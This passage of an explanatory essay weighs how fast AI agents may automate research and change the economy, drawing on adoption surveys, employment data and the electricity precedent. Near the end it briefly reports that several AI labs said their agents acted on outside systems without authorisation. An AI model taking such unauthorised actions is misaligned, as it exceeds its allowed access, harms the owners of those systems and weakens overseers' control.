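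OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A forecaster can't count the whole of such a task as automated, because a researcher has to stay available to step in, and a badly timed interruption can set back the researcher's other work by longer than the interruption lasts.

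In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an independent test that went beyond well-defined tasks, Kirgis and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to please when they judge work on their own questions. Still, the result matches METR's finding that agents designed poor tests of AI, and it suggests that the engineering is no longer the main obstacle.

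Outsiders can also check how widely AI developers use AI to write code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related software projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period, 17% of accepted pull requests showed traceable signs of AI use. The true share is probably higher, because a developer can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace. The company that He and colleagues studied labels about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and Anthropic gives a similar figure for its code, but the measures differ too much to compare closely. Even allowing for hidden use, the rest of the field may not work like the leading companies.

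### The electric motor and the factory floor

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They expect the last step to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

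Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, because their machines were still arranged around the central shaft that had carried the engine's power. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work and retrained the staff.

He and colleagues found something similar in software. AI raised developers' output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also uses more modern technology, so its age may not be the cause. Output rose only slightly when the target was announced, and most of the growth came as each developer gained experience with the tools. This pattern also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

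Software can spread faster than motors because nobody has to rewire a building to start using ChatGPT, but trying a tool is different from reorganising a firm around it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. Large firms are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

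A better reply is that capable agents could speed up their own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which could not help redesign a factory, an agent might read a company's documents, connect its old computer systems, and move its records into the new ones while the staff carried on working. This would remove some of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but only if agents are good at goal pursuit. If a system only answered questions, people would still have to reorganise the firm themselves, however good its advice.

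Such an agent would also need to learn how a particular firm works, and there is little sign of that ability yet. In a test Epoch AI published in July 2026, models played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and showed little evidence of learning from experience. Even an agent that learned quickly would have to wait for managers to agree, contracts to run out and regulators to give permission. The electrical precedent is therefore a good reason to expect a gap between the first capable agent and a changed economy, though it doesn't reliably indicate how many years adoption will take.

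### Effects that growth figures miss

Official growth figures leave out some of AI's benefits, including the value consumers get beyond what they pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI was providing American consumers with $172 billion a year of this value by early 2026, up 54% from a year earlier. That equals only about half a percent of US output.

Average employment figures can likewise hide an effect on a small group. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) uses payroll records to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. The differences since ChatGPT's release are modest across all workers but much clearer for those aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This age group held 7.4% of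 the jobs in the sample in late 2022, so even if all of them had worked in the most exposed jobs, a 19% fall would have reduced total employment by only 1.4%.

Some evidence suggests a link between goal pursuit and AI's effects on jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment trends were related to how often people in an occupation used AI to automate tasks, but not to how often they used it to assist their own work. Systems that complete a task may therefore affect jobs differently from systems that help someone think. However, this is a correlation, and employers may have cut junior jobs in the same occupations for other reasons, such as overhiring during the pandemic.

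Other effects don't depend on firms reorganising. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview's release. Partners of Anthropic had been using the model to find and fix such vulnerabilities, which probably accounts for much of the rise. In 2026 several AI laboratories also reported that their agents had acted on outside systems without authorisation, so AI agents' pursuit of goals can have significant consequences before AI transforms the economy.

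Governments therefore need to watch for different signs depending on what they want to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI becomes able to do, while policy on jobs can respond to changes in the labour market as they appear. Economic growth of 5% a year, for example, would be the wrong indicator of when to start worrying about agents.
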